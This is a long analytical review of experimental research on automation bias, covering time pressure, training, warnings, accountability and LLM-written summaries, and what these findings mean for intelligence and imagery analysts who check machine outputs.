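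*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* provides a more direct test. The researchers asked 129 members of the American public whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People gave an answer, saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system, and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

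| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the verdict (calculated from reported averages) | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Correct after seeing the verdict | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Changed their answer | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Drop in correct answers when the system was wrong, as a share of those first given | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

The system helped most when people had the least time. People also changed their answers more often under time pressure, which the researchers interpret as greater reliance on the system. But people whose first answers are worse will disagree with an accurate system more often, so they have more chances to change their answers. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people switched to the system's answer in just under half of their disagreements with it, whether they had 2 seconds or 10. Most of the apparent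 rise in reliance could therefore come from worse first answers.

The last row of the table is more worrying because it suggests that time pressure may make people less able to resist wrong advice. When the system was wrong, people lost 44% of their right answers with 2 seconds and 31% with 10. The researchers found no significant increase in accepted errors, but they compared drops in percentage points, and people with less time had fewer right answers to lose. However, the system made only two errors per person at each time limit, so the difference between 44% and 31% could be due to chance. People also had to decide without seeing the photographs again, whereas an analyst can usually go back to the image.

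Rosbach and colleagues tested professionals, which makes their experiment more relevant to analysts. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI system. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown.

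Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. They then counted how often experts who had been right without the AI moved to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was wrong. This happened in 19 of 280 decisions without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7% in both cases.

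The 280 decisions behind that 7% include those on which the AI was right, so the figure is not the rate at which experts accepted wrong advice. It may also include some changes that the AI did not cause, because estimates of this kind vary a lot, and an expert who repeats one two weeks later could fall on the other side of the threshold without any advice. A second unaided round would have shown how often that happens.

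The countdown did move the experts closer to the AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), the average rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54. For an expert whose first estimate was 20% when the AI's was 40%, that would raise the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%. Such a small shift would seldom carry an estimate across the threshold, which may be why the number of reversals did not change. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The average fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, as much as the countdown raised it.

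Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that pressure made the accepted errors more severe. The final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 reversals with the countdown and 19.4 in the 19 without it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the experiment, puts reliance in these cases at 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without it. But with 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

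The researchers acknowledge that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown. Analysts with thousands of detections to review face the same kind of pressure. They can spend longer on a difficult image if they spend less time on others, which a countdown doesn't allow. An experiment with a countdown therefore leaves out the decision about which outputs to check.

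### More errors accepted, higher accuracy

Time pressure can raise people's overall accuracy even if it makes them accept more of a machine's errors. Suppose software labels 1,000 objects as "launcher" or "not a launcher" and is right about 900 of them. An analyst with plenty of time accepts 80% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones, and so classifies 790 objects correctly. Under pressure, the same analyst accepts 95% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones, and classifies 895 correctly.

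| | Plenty of time | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 790 of 1,000 | 895 of 1,000 |

The analyst accepts twice as many errors but makes 105 more correct decisions. The analyst's d′ is about 1.4 in both cases, so almost all of the change is in the criterion.

With these acceptance rates, pressure improves accuracy only if the software is right more than two thirds of the time. If the software were right on only 320 of the 1,000 objects, pressure would reduce correct decisions from 732 to 576.

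Rieger and colleagues cite experiments by Rice and others in which extreme time pressure did make people rely more on an aid. They point out that this could improve performance if the aid were better than the person. Yet none of the deadline experiments described above found that pressure raised overall accuracy. In the invented example, pressure changes only the analyst's willingness to accept labels, but in practice it also makes people worse at judging the images. Software can make up for some of that loss, as it did in the face-matching experiment, but it doesn't make a rushed decision better than an unhurried one.

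An agency that measures how often its analysts accept wrong outputs should therefore do so at the workload they actually face.

### Heavy workloads and tampered data

Workload matters even more if an enemy can tamper with the data. Daly (2002) examined this problem in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a US Air Force thesis supervised by David Biros. The experiment used a simulated command-and-control system and varied how much people trusted its automation and how much work they had to do. People who trusted the automation more generally used it more, but a heavy workload weakened this relationship.

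One interpretation is that busy people keep using a system they distrust because they have no time for an alternative. For example, people with little to do might use the automation 80% of the time if they trust it and 40% if they don't, while busy people might use it 80% and 70% of the time. But the relationship between trust and use would also weaken if the figures for busy people were 50% and 40%, because they had less time even for a system they trusted. Only the first pattern would make tampering more dangerous.

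Daly cites earlier research by Skitka, Mosier and others that supports the first interpretation. People used automation more as information became harder to verify, regardless of how reliable the information was. An analyst who has heard that a data feed may be false could therefore keep using it during a busy shift.

An enemy could also increase the workload by putting out many cheap decoys. In the queue example, 2,400 extra detections cut the number of thorough checks in half. Most of the decoys would get only a glance, so they would not have to survive a thorough check. An agency that warns its analysts about deception should also shorten their queues or add staff, so that they have time to act on the warning.

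## Training, warnings and accountability

An agency worried about automation bias will probably start with a warning, a training course or a rule about who answers for mistakes, because these cost less than hiring more analysts. All three should make analysts check the software more, but that helps only if they check in the right places. An analyst could carefully examine every box the software draws and still never open the scenes where it drew none.

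### Explaining the errors

NASA's early research on automation bias also tested several remedies. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly simulated missions like the earlier ones, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, and the students knew it could be wrong. Students received different guidance in training about checking the aid.

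| What students learned in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They *could* check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| They *must* check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check it, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 (43%) |

Explaining the errors, and how to avoid them, cut commission errors by about a third compared with the standard training. Simply ordering students to check had no significant effect. The benefit may not last, since only a five-minute practice session separated the training from the test. Students may also have learned from the explanation what the researchers would count.

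Students who knew exactly which mistake to avoid still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The students' results are consistent with that conclusion, although training and instructions did reduce one form of the bias.

The training had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick draw the same distinction in their journal article on crews and solo performers. A likely reason is that people can tell from a wrong instruction when to check and which gauge to look at. When the aid gives no instruction, they have to keep watching everything while they steer. An analyst who has taken a course on automation bias might likewise question more of the boxes marked on an image without spending more time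 on the unmarked parts.

Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" after every instruction. The prompt made no difference, perhaps because it appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, so it gave students no reason to check one more than another.

Students working in pairs also made no fewer errors than students working alone. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. If the two had overlooked events independently, and each had missed 31% of them, the average in this experiment, both would have missed only about 10%. A second analyst who sees the same boxes as the first may therefore add much less protection than an agency expects.

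### Warnings that send people to the wrong place

*Check the box!* (2023) tested a warning on 93 people, mostly psychology students, playing recruiters. They chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that supposedly rated the applicants' suitability. The researchers planted three mistakes per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognize an academic title. One group read a warning that such systems can err and that it was essential to check all the relevant information.

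For the first job, people with the warning opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information on applicants, compared with 8.3 for people without it. But they did not choose significantly more of the right applicants for either job. The two groups averaged 4.39 and 4.10 correct choices out of five for the first job, and 4.39 and 4.46 for the second. Scores were already so high that the warning could not have raised them much, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

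People given the warning also did some of their extra checking in the wrong place. For the second job, the only significant increase was in reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the planted mistakes were visible elsewhere. People given the warning made no better decisions, yet they rated their own decisions at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 among those not given it.

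A warning to imagery analysts should be specific enough that they know what to look for, such as "This detector often labels fuel trucks as launchers when they are parked on concrete" rather than "The system may make errors."

In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid erred more often made fewer errors themselves, which seems to support the use of warnings. However, students who checked more would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes, so checking could have caused their low opinion of the aid, rather than the reverse.

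### Letting people experience failures

Seeing an aid fail may be more convincing than a warning that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid announced and diagnosed faults, and the operator could check the underlying readings. The results come from 23 engineering students, all of whom were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterward how well they had detected the faults.

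In the test, the aid worked properly for the first nine faults and then failed to announce the tenth. That fault was overlooked by 80% of the students who had only heard about failures, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them, apparently two people out of eleven. The students who had experienced failures also checked the readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. The reduction in omission errors is the largest in any of the training experiments described here, though it comes from very few people.

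The training had no effect on commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention to the readings when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn to distrust only the specific function that failed. Analysts whose training includes only false boxes could therefore remain as likely as before to skip an image that has no boxes.

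The difference in omission errors had almost disappeared by the next unannounced fault, three faults later, because the untrained group had improved and only 22% of them overlooked it. They had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training. The students could learn this way because a missed fault in a life-support system eventually pushes the readings out of range. An analyst who misses a launcher may never find out, so training with known images is likely to matter more for analysts than for these students.

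Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* (2010) that experience can reduce commission errors too if the aid's earlier failure was a wrong diagnosis. They tested 88 engineering students in a later version of the simulation. All had passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid and had been told to cross-check every diagnosis it gave. For half, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

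| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is significant, but nearly all of it comes from the students who saw only five correct diagnoses. Among those who saw 20, which took about two hours, the difference was one person, so the effect of one failure may wear off. But students in this group who had seen a failure still checked more of the relevant readings throughout (97% compared with 92%), and took no longer to do it.

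More checking would not have prevented all the errors. Of the eleven students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. In the distinction drawn by Jovchevski and others, they appear to have had the evidence without ever knowing that it contradicted the machine. A log of whether an analyst opened the original image would not show this, but asking the analyst to write down what the object looks like might.

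### Planting errors during ordinary work

If the effect of a failure wears off, analysts need to experience failures regularly. *Check the box!* suggests deliberately building errors into a system and pointing them out when users overlook them. For imagery, an agency could take images of real launchers, remove the boxes that mark the launchers, and mix the images into the normal workload.

This could also make targets more common among the unflagged images. In the invented wide-area search, 5 of the 860 unflagged scenes held a launcher, or 0.6%. Adding 20 planted ones would raise the share to 2.8% and give analysts about 2% more scenes to read. If analysts miss unflagged launchers partly because they almost never see one, as the Sandia experiments suggest, the planted ones should help them find more of the real ones.

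The method has drawbacks, though. Analysts who expect more launchers will also report more that do not exist, and each one-percentage-point rise in their false-alarm rate would add about nine false reports from the 855 empty scenes. The agency must also make sure that no planted launcher reaches an intelligence report. Planting errors in unflagged scenes achieves nothing if the queue is so long that nobody opens those scenes.

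### Making people answerable

People who share a task with a machine may feel less responsible for the result and put less effort into it. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. If feeling less responsible causes the errors, holding people accountable should reduce them.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulation experiment, published in 2000 by Skitka and others, in which people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less prone to automation bias. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. People with the less reliable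 aid made more identification errors, but accountability removed this difference. This fits the idea that accountable people check more, since checking matters most when the aid is often wrong. But the result combines all identification errors, so it doesn't show whether accountability reduced firing on friends or failures to recognize enemies.

In a less encouraging study of professionals, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance. The pilots may already have felt accountable for a safe flight, leaving little for the experiment to add. Later analysis of the data did find that pilots who reported an inner sense of accountability performed better. However, a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and fly carefully, so this is weak evidence that an agency could get the same benefit by assigning responsibility.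 Working analysts are probably more like these pilots than like undergraduates.

In *Check the box!*, a formal notice of responsibility also failed to make people check more or choose better. One group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. They reported feeling more responsible than people who did not get the notice.

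### What analysts answer for

One explanation given in the paper for this failure is that accountability improves people's decisions when they must justify how they decided, but not when they are judged on the outcome. Justifying a decision requires them to show what they examined, while people judged on the outcome may conclude that the machine is usually right and that agreeing with it is the safest way to avoid blame.

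Whether analysts answer for accuracy or for speed should also matter. In the earlier calculation about heat maps, a two-minute check was not worthwhile because an uncaught error wasted only 30 minutes. If accountability for accuracy raises that loss to an hour, the check becomes worthwhile. But if the agency counts only how many detections the analyst clears in a shift, the same check takes two minutes away from clearing detections and brings the analyst no benefit. Accountability for output could therefore make automation bias worse, even though the analyst takes the responsibility seriously.

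Even accountability for accuracy can give analysts a reason to demand more evidence before reporting a launcher, because false reports come to light more often than missed launchers. Analysts would then make fewer commission errors but also report fewer real launchers. Records of which areas an analyst searched would make it easier to hold analysts accountable for omissions, since nobody would need to know whether a launcher had been there.

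### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another approach is to have analysts examine an image before the software's boxes appear. The boxes then cannot influence their first search, and a lack of boxes cannot lead them to assume the image is empty before they have searched it. Analysts also form their own judgment, which they can compare with the software's output.

People who make a judgment before seeing the machine's advice may still abandon that judgment, as some of the West Point cadets did in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues. Seeing the advice second can also make people less willing to accept it when it is good. In the laboratory cancer searches described earlier, showing the marks late reduced misses overall but raised the miss rate for correctly marked cancers by five percentage points.

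Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the detector misses. In the invented search, the detector marks 45 of the 50 launchers. If showing the marks late raised the analyst's miss rate on those 45 by five percentage points, the analyst would miss an average of 2.25 more launchers. To offset that, the analyst's detection rate on the five unmarked launchers would have to rise by 45 points. If the detector marked only 30 of the 50, the analyst would miss 1.5 more marked launchers and would need to improve by only 7.5 points on the 20 unmarked ones. Judging first is therefore most attractive when the detector is weak, or when the agency has moved it to a new region and not yet tested it there.

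Opening the 860 unflagged scenes for 30 seconds each would also add more than seven hours. An agency could instead hide the marks on a random sample of scenes until the analyst has finished. That would keep analysts in practice and show how well they do without the software.

People may prefer to see automated advice after looking at the evidence themselves. *Check the box!* cites research by Langer and others on recruiters, in which people who saw an automated ranking before the applicants' details were less satisfied with their decisions and felt less capable than those who saw it afterward.

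### Two air-defense systems

Organizations can also change the rules for how people use a machine. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army runs its Patriot air-defense system with how the US Navy runs a similar one, Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, can classify them as friendly or hostile, and can launch interceptors without human input. The comparison covers operators who decide whether to fire, often within seconds, rather than intelligence analysts.

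The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of judgment. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which encouraged crews to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person had confirmed the wrong identification, so requiring human approval had not provided an independent check.

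The Navy tended to rely on its crews rather than on automation. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. Yet in 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* had rejected a correct identification. Aegis showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before.

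Patriot crews accepted wrong outputs and an Aegis crew rejected a correct one, which matches the two services' leanings. But a few accidents cannot show how often each system's operators made either kind of error, or that the rules caused them. The incidents were also 15 years apart and involved different threats. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed Patriot's displays and software, so different rules alone might not have prevented the deaths.

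The comparison is more useful as a guide to which rules an agency can change. The agency can decide whether a detection goes into a report unless someone objects or only after someone approves it, and whether the approver sees the software's label first. It also needs a rule for when time runs out. The Navy manual's rule for crews who were short of time and had received no correct friendly response was "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An intelligence agency can usually do something safer and pass the detection on, clearly marked as unchecked.

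## Language-model summaries and assessments

An analyst who doubts a detection box can look at the vehicle in the same image. A language-model summary replaces the documents it describes, so checking it means opening the originals and doing the work the summary was supposed to save.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for analysts who watch computer networks for attacks, describes earlier research with 18 such analysts and 50 real incidents. In that research, summaries that an LLM wrote on its own often left out critical details or got facts wrong. A summary can also change a document's tone without misstating any fact. According to UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?*, LLM summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews they condensed in 26.5% of cases.

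### Five reports and a summary

Suppose an analyst has to brief a commander on the basis of these five invented reports:

| | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Satellite image | Two long vehicles under nets at a northern quarry, possibly launchers |
| **2** | Informant | A driver heard that a missile unit would move north |
| **3** | Allied intelligence service | The same driver's account, passed on by another route |
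| **4** | Radio intercept | A fuel convoy has left for the north, destination unknown |
| **5** | Local newspaper | Army engineers are storing bridge sections at the quarry |

An LLM produces this summary: "Two sources report that a missile unit is moving north. Imagery shows two launchers at a northern quarry, and a fuel convoy has left to supply them." It is clear and plausible, but it has four faults.

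| Fault | Error if the analyst relies on it | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| "Possibly launchers" became "launchers" | Commission | Open report 1 |
| One driver became "two sources" | Commission | Compare reports 2 and 3 |
| The convoy's purpose is invented | Commission | Open report 4 |
| The bridge sections are missing | Omission | Open report 5 |

The newspaper report may be the most important of the five, because a bridge section under a net could look like a launcher. But the summary gives the analyst no reason to open it. Citations would help with the other three faults but not with this one, since they lead only to reports used in the summary.

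If there were only five reports, the analyst could read them all. If a summary cited four reports out of 200 and each took three minutes to read, checking the citations would take 12 minutes and reading the rest nearly ten hours. Reading 20 of the uncited reports at random would take an hour, but if only one uncited report were important, the analyst would find it only about one time in ten.

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing ask how to verify that LLM summaries are objective and traceable to their sources. Traceability is useful, but a summary could omit the newspaper report even if every sentence in it were traceable.

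*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that text also makes automation bias harder to measure. An analyst might correct "launchers" to "possible launchers" and accept everything else. Researchers would have to count acceptance claim by claim and separately list what the summary should have included.

### Checking values from company reports

The largest relevant experiment avoided these difficulties by asking people about one number at a time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and accepted or rejected one figure for each. The researchers designed the wrong figures to resemble real LLM errors and scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

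Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to click "incorrect", but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The additional work seems mainly to have made people readier to accept any figure, right or wrong, although Beck and colleagues emphasize the extra errors accepted.

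Disputing a sentence in a summary takes more effort than typing a number, because the analyst has to find the source and rewrite the claim. An agency could let analysts mark a sentence as doubtful with one click and leave the correction for later. This should reveal more errors, but it should also lead analysts to mark more correct sentences as doubtful.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those with less favorable views accepted fewer wrong figures and rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But people who are skeptical of AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read, so persuading analysts to be skeptical might not have the same effect.

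Skepticism also helped because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. For example, a skeptic might catch 70% of wrong figures and accept 70% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% of wrong figures and accepts 75% of right ones. With four in seven figures wrong, the skeptic would judge 70% of all figures correctly and the enthusiast 66%. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the enthusiast would be more accurate, with 74% correct to the skeptic's 70%.

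The kind of error mattered much more than the requirement to correct it. People caught 82% of errors that resembled typing mistakes and about 77% of those that used a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. Similarly, an analyst is more likely to notice a misspelled place name in a summary than an unjustified inference.

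Neither a bonus for accuracy nor the quality of the first three figures had a meaningful effect. People who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more careful later, perhaps because many did not notice the errors. Seeing failures did help the students in Bahner and colleagues' life-support experiment, but the experimenter had told them how well they had detected those failures.

### Deciding whether text is classified

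Sandia also tested derivative classifiers, whose work is closer to an intelligence analyst's. They are technical experts who compare a document with a guide to decide whether it contains classified information. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) gave 14 participants 24 paragraphs about a weapon system, 16 of them classified. Half of the paragraphs came with a correct suggestion from a model, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Participants' sensitivity (d′) was higher with correct suggestions than with none, and lower with wrong ones.

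The most dangerous wrong suggestion is that a classified paragraph is unclassified, because it could lead to the release of secrets. When a machine-learning model made this mistake, people identified 25% fewer classified paragraphs than they did unaided. The model showed a score, a list of terms and highlighted words with its label. When a rule-based model gave the same wrong label without any explanation, people's accuracy did not fall significantly.

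Stites and colleagues conclude that people complied more when the model gave them more information. Dougherty found the same with written explanations of hurricane damage, so the conclusion is plausible. However, for each model, each person probably saw only two mislabeled classified paragraphs, so the 25% is based on about 28 decisions.

In a second experiment, seven people reviewed whole documents of up to 113 pages with an interactive guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time for correct decisions by 42%. The effect of wrong suggestions is unknown because the estimate ranges from 85% worse to 113% better. People who agreed with a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were more confident than those who correctly rejected one.

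These participants had the original text in front of them. An analyst who reads only a summary has less chance of noticing a mistake.

### Wrong advice from an LLM

The clearest evidence on the effects of wrong LLM advice comes from medicine. Qazi et al. (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

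| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, and all the cases were equally difficult, physicians with wrong advice got about 62% of the altered cases right instead of about 90%. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

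The trial had no group without AI, so the harm is difficult to judge. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 62% of those cases correctly, the wrong advice did not mislead them on balance, and they only missed the benefit of correct advice. The trial shows that a 20-hour course did not remove the problem, but without an untrained group it cannot show whether the course reduced it.

### When the advice comes with sources

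When a tool cites its sources, people can check its answers against them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested such a tool with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, saw an LLM's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

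| | At least one source seemed to support the LLM | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| LLM right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| LLM wrong, physician right at first: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Judging the case first did not protect these physicians from error when a source seemed to support the wrong answer. Skipping the sources does not explain their mistake, because the task required them to rate each one. In the invented example, an analyst who opened reports 2 and 3 would find that both do mention a missile unit moving north.

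Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so the sources may not have caused the difference. Physicians who already believed the answer may have been more inclined to see support for it. Relying on apparent support was also usually sensible: when most of the physicians who rated a question thought that a source supported the LLM's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not.

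*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about adding material to an answer. When an AI was wrong, the odds of a correct rating were about half as high for raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments as for unaided raters. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant for raters who saw only the AI's overall judgment or whose assistance included no judgment.

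How people use an LLM's answer may show whether they rely on it too much. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted misinformation in the answers. People who were seldom misled tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the response, while those who were often misled kept returning to it. An agency could look for the same pattern in its logs, though analysts may also return to a summary because the task is hard.

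### Human and AI authors

Many writers worry that fluent text persuades people more than other machine output does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, judged this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A simple test would show one group a wrong claim in a polished paragraph and another group the same claim as a bare label.

Knowing that a machine wrote a text can also make readers less likely to agree with it. Gerwen et al. gave master's students eight threat reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center and attributed each final recommendation to either a human expert or an AI. The students disagreed more often with recommendations attributed to an AI. Those with more security expertise agreed with recommendations more often, while expertise in machine learning made no difference. Students did not see the AI's recommendations as more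 biased than the human expert's.

If the recommendations were sound, the extra disagreement was algorithm aversion. But the experiment varied the label on the advice, not its quality, so it cannot show whether students would have caught more of an AI's mistakes. The participants also had mixed experience, and Gerwen et al. call for further experiments with security professionals.

Military personnel can be wary of AI too. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and explanations reduced it. Analysts may be less guarded with text, since approving a strike is a much graver decision than accepting a sentence in a summary. Mistakes in text can still have serious consequences, as with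 the false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship that Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

### Tools built for intelligence work

Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) present PADTHAI-MM, a nine-step design method, and use it to develop a summary tool called READIT. The method relies on a scorecard derived from the US intelligence community's analytic standards. The scorecard covers, among other things, how well a system describes its sources, expresses uncertainty and considers alternatives.

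READIT groups news reports by topic and summarizes them. The researchers made a basic version and a fuller one, which added charts of related topics, an explanation of how the system worked, and access to the original documents behind each summary. In the evaluation, 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security each used one version to look for a terrorist plot in fictional news, then wrote a 250-word report on it.

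*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) found signs of improvement in trust but not in the quality of the reports. Analysts found the fuller version more credible and less risky, and trusted its purpose more. But when four researchers compared the reports with the true story, the average score was 2.82 with the fuller version and 3.33 with the basic one.

That difference was not significant. With 11 and 12 analysts in the groups, the true effect could be anywhere from about two points worse to one point better. Analysts also rated the accuracy of the fuller version at 3.18 out of 4, compared with 1.92 for the basic one, although both appear to have used the same summarization model. The researchers did not plant errors in the summaries, so the experiment does not show whether access to the originals helped analysts catch errors.

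Such tools helped soldiers analyze news reports in a German experiment. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 soldiers, most or all of them on a master's program in intelligence, half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. The soldiers worked from 50 news articles, a third of them irrelevant. Fourteen of them had an LLM-based search, automatic summaries and highlighted names and places. When graded by comparison with experienced analysts' answers, these 14 averaged 18.2 points and the others 11.5. Their probability estimates were also closer to the analysts'.

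Nearly all the clear gains came on questions with short, factual answers. The tool made no significant difference on questions that required an argument. The articles contained two incompatible accounts. Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike with sarin, while Syria, Russia and Iran blamed a rebel store of gas that conventional bombs had hit. A summary that dropped one account or blended the two would be especially misleading, but Nitzl and colleagues did not test how soldiers would respond to one. They report that the LLM added too much from its training data to the summaries with some settings. The soldiers had to cite a source for every answer, which may have encouraged them to open the articles.

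No published experiment seems to have given working intelligence analysts summaries that came from a 2026 model and contained known errors. READIT's summaries came from a model published in 2020, and the version of ChatGPT used in the Pakistani trial is also well out of date.

### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Today's models make fewer mistakes than those in most of these experiments, but people may accept a larger share of the mistakes that remain. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read tissue images with AI assistance. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 readings, adopting a wrong prediction made the pathologist less accurate, which amounts to 0.2% of all readings but 10% of the model's errors.

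A better model can raise the acceptance rate even if nobody's trust changes. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 values and makes ten errors of each of the four kinds in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and a newer model makes only the ten that involve a misunderstood rule. At the rates in that experiment, the results would be:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 40 | 10 |
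| Errors people accept | about 13 | about 7 |
| Share of errors accepted | 33% | 69% |

The acceptance rate doubles because the easy errors are gone, but the number of accepted errors falls by about half. An agency that looked only at the rate would wrongly conclude that the newer model had made things worse.

Trust may also grow as errors become rarer, and Stites and colleagues warn that people could then overlook more of them. But even if people accepted all ten of the newer model's errors, fewer would get through than the 13 under the older model. The total would rise only if the agency used the newer model for more documents.

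The same calculation for summaries requires knowing what they left out. An agency could find out by giving analysts sets of reports like the five above, with summaries from the model it uses. Some analysts would get a summary that included the bridge sections, some would get one that omitted them, and a third group would read only the original reports. Comparing the share of analysts in each group who mentioned the bridge sections in their own reports would show how many omissions the summary had caused.

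## Reports from inside intelligence and targeting units

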